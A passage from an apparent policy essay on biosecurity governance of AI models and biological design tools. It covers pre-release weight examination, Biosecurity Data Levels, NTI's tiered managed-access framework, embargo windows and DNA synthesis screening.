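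For a domestic developer, an authority's best available option is to examine the weights before publication and require a period in which the model runs only on the developer's servers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Eleven days is too short for a biological examination, but a two-month hosted period would allow a full one, including attempts to remove the safeguards. It would also delay researchers who need the weights, so the authority should require it only for models that do well on screening tests.

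### Foreign developers

Moonshot and the other Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open-weight models have no obligations to British and American evaluators. UK AISI and CAISI nevertheless tested Kimi K3 soon after its release and found it well below the latest frontier models at hacking. Their published assessment did not cover biology. Adding biological tests would be the easiest improvement, since evaluators need no foreign government's permission to test a model that is on sale or free to download.

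Chinese institutions also publish on biological risk. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, which covers both Chinese and American models, calls for stronger testing and screening of DNA orders. The paper and the statement that Chinese scientists signed in London suggest that Chinese and American evaluators could agree on some points. They could exchange harmless test tasks, grading methods and overall results without sharing unreleased models. Neither side could verify that the other had reported its worst results, but each could repeat the tests on the other's public models.

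A government could also make testing a condition of selling a hosted foreign model in its market, much as the EU does, but that would not stop anyone from downloading the weights. Borders also don't reliably keep foreign users away from domestic models. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic's conclusion that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls".

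### Systems that a developer keeps to itself

Nobody outside the companies knows how many high-uplift systems they use internally. Access is limited to employees, but Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass the identity checks and monitoring that constrain outside users. An employee may also have a legitimate reason to use a version without filters, which makes misuse harder to notice. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* observes that limiting access to biological models may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do.

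Internal use also affects warning time. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent follows four months after release, an authority that examined the model before internal use would have seven months' warning, compared with at most four if it waited until release. This is a strong reason to apply review triggers to internal deployment, as the SAFE AI Act would.

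An authority with that power could set conditions that fit a workplace, such as requiring the developer to log biological queries to unfiltered versions, limit the number of employees who have them, and have a second person approve any project on dangerous pathogens. It would still depend on the company to disclose the model. Compute records from data centres and protection for whistleblowers would help it find undisclosed models, though a small specialised model could use little compute and be known to few employees.

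### Biological design tools

Many biological design tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The surveyors assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open. Reclassifying a few tools could shift that percentage, because it covers only a subset of the 57. The survey also found no correlation between how easily people could misuse a tool and how freely they could obtain it, which suggests that developers had not been restricting the riskier ones.

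The general compute triggers miss these tools. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, has 40 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 9 trillion DNA letters. By the usual estimate, its training took:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about 2 per cent of the 10²⁶ in President Biden's order. It is over 20 times the order's separate threshold for biological models, which is no longer in force. Smaller tools need far less computing. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, notes that the EU's AI Act excludes models used exclusively for scientific research.

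Lowering the compute threshold would catch more tools without showing which are dangerous. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous capabilities instead of checking them against lists of pathogens. In 2025 they gave examples of such capabilities and found that scientists had fully demonstrated only one of these. A trigger based on what a tool does and what data its developer used could therefore be narrow.

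Some developers already limit their models' capabilities by leaving data out of training. The team behind Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, which made the model worse at predictions about them. Another group later restored some of that ability by training the model further on the kind of data left out. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data to exclude. She wants legitimate researchers to have the data, but doesn't want it to be downloaded anonymously and untracked.

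### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black, Pannu and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed controls on the biological data themselves. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in detail. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels (BSLs), but the numbers don't correspond, so an experiment at BSL-3 does not automatically produce BDL-3 data. Above BDL-1, each level adds its controls to those of the level below.

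| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access | Technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits, risk scores, a record of stated purpose |
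| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks, alerts shared between institutions |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approved use | Secure research environment, decoy data, recognition of a user's typing and mouse movements |
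| BDL-4 | What makes viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance | Full record of the data's origin, facial recognition, monitoring models trained across institutions |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way in systems such as OpenSAFELY in England. The operator could also stop anyone from exporting the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing systems do not support very large AI training runs. They also warn that keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project may be very difficult or impossible.

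The rules would cover only newly created data, and they would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with federal grants. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write them. The lead scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. If Congress did not act, NIH could issue a first version of the rules for its grantees.

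Leaving existing data alone avoids a futile attempt to recall files that people have already copied. It also means the scheme would do least at BDL-1, where public archives already hold many viral sequences, and most at BDL-3 and BDL-4, where scientists have yet to run many of the important experiments. The scheme assumes that AI models need measurements of what a virus does as well as its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone. If larger models could predict the most dangerous traits this way, the upper levels would protect much less.

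Restrictions could also slow the response to an outbreak, when scientists most need to share data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Officials should write that exception in advance and name a person who can invoke it within hours.

### NTI's managed access framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, assigns finished tools to four risk levels. People who use a model through a hosted interface face only the checks that would apply to a download one level lower, because the host keeps control of the model.

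| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that avoid existing immunity and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
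| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A developer would identify a legitimate user by checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. A user who must also show a reason would have a video call or present government identification, and provide evidence, such as publications, that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would examine funding documents or plans and might contact a colleague who knows the work. DNA suppliers make similar checks, but they go further for their riskiest orders and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

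A tool's level rises if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Evo 2 resembles the example for level 2, but scientists have since used it to design working viruses that infect bacteria. A model's level can therefore rise because of someone else's experiment after its weights are already public. Developers of broad models should probably offer a hosted version first and publish the weights only after outside scientists have tested what the model can do.

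The checks also cost money. An academic group with high staff turnover may struggle to vet users for years after a grant ends, and scientists at new or poorly funded institutions may find it hard to prove their legitimacy. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders pay for shared platforms and that people, not only automated checks, assess unusual cases. *Know your scientist* instead proposes that researchers apply through their own institution, which would vouch for them. Small developers would then have less vetting to do, but start-ups would need an established institution to sponsor them, and a military institute could vouch for the kind of project that worried Anthropic.

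### What each scheme grades and who enforces it

The Biosecurity Data Levels grade data by what a model could learn from it, while NTI's framework grades the finished model. A dangerous tool trained entirely on old public data would escape the data levels, but NTI's framework would still cover it. Someone who obtained BDL-4 data and built a private tool would bypass NTI's user checks, so only controls on the data could stop that person. The two would work best together. For example, the weights of a model trained on BDL-4 data could stay in a secure research environment, and vetted scientists could use the model through a hosted interface.

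The two proposals differ more in enforcement. Bloomfield and colleagues want binding rules, although a statute would still have to set the penalties. NTI relies on developers, hosting platforms and funders to take part voluntarily, so a developer that ignored the framework might lose a grant or a place on a platform but would break no law. Voluntary rules can start sooner and spread across borders through funders and journals, but they are least likely to reach the careless developers who need them most.

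A government could begin by making NTI's checks a condition of public research funding and computing time, since many design tools come from universities, which depend on such funding. It could then use the results to write binding rules for level 4. Neither scheme would recover the tools already in circulation, so defences against those tools have to work at later steps on the path to a weapon.

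### Warning time and DNA synthesis screening

One objection to early access is that an equally capable free model will arrive within months. This is a sound objection for a design tool that its makers publish on the day they finish it, because defenders get no warning. It also means that a restricted release can't be treated as permanent protection. For frontier models, the best reply comes from Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), who argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that defenders can use the period between discovering a capability and its wide release, which they call the embargo window, to reduce the harm that follows.

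Their example comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious software flaws before the company extended access to about 150 more organisations. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that reaches millions of machines overnight. The closest equivalent is an update to the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and check the customer. Someone who gets a harmful design from any source, including an open-weight model, must still turn it into physical material, and for most people that means ordering DNA.

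AI can weaken this defence by redesigning a hazardous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Early access lets screening teams test whether a new model produces designs that their software misses, and improve the software before an open-weight model can produce such designs too. If an update takes four months to build, check and install, and open-weight models catch up four months after a new model's release, suppliers have just enough time when the examination ends on release day. If a month-long examination only starts that day, the update will be a month late.

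Some improvements will take longer than any likely early-access window. *Beyond sequence similarity* discusses software that would assess sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble. Building it would require large, sensitive sets of harmful and harmless examples, then several rounds of design and testing. The paper suggests starting with well-documented toxins, where new examples would reveal little. Governments should fund this work now and use early access to test the software against each new model, because no team could start after an alarming result and finish within four months.

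Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings also think 30 days is too short for biology. They would end an embargo when defenders had finished an agreed task, such as a screening update or a validated diagnostic test, rather than on a fixed date. That suits the embargo's purpose better, but a developer could wait indefinitely for an underfunded laboratory to finish. A deadline that could be extended only for a stated reason would protect both developers and defenders.

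More warning time cannot close some gaps in DNA screening. Chan and colleagues note that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on benchtop machines, so some users need no outside supplier. Whether an order is screened also depends on where the buyer places it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* proposes four tiers of oversight for places and sectors, based on how capable their users are, how easily they can obtain DNA, and how good the local rules are. A university that orders only from screened suppliers would be in the lowest tier, while a growing industry with patchy screening would need closer attention.

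Compulsory screening has unusually wide support. Leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have jointly called for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to the Shanghai laboratory's report. Compulsory screening would work whether a design came from an examined model, a foreign one or a tool unknown to any authority. To make use of early access, an authority would also need cleared contacts at the main suppliers, including foreign ones, because an attacker refused by one supplier can try another.
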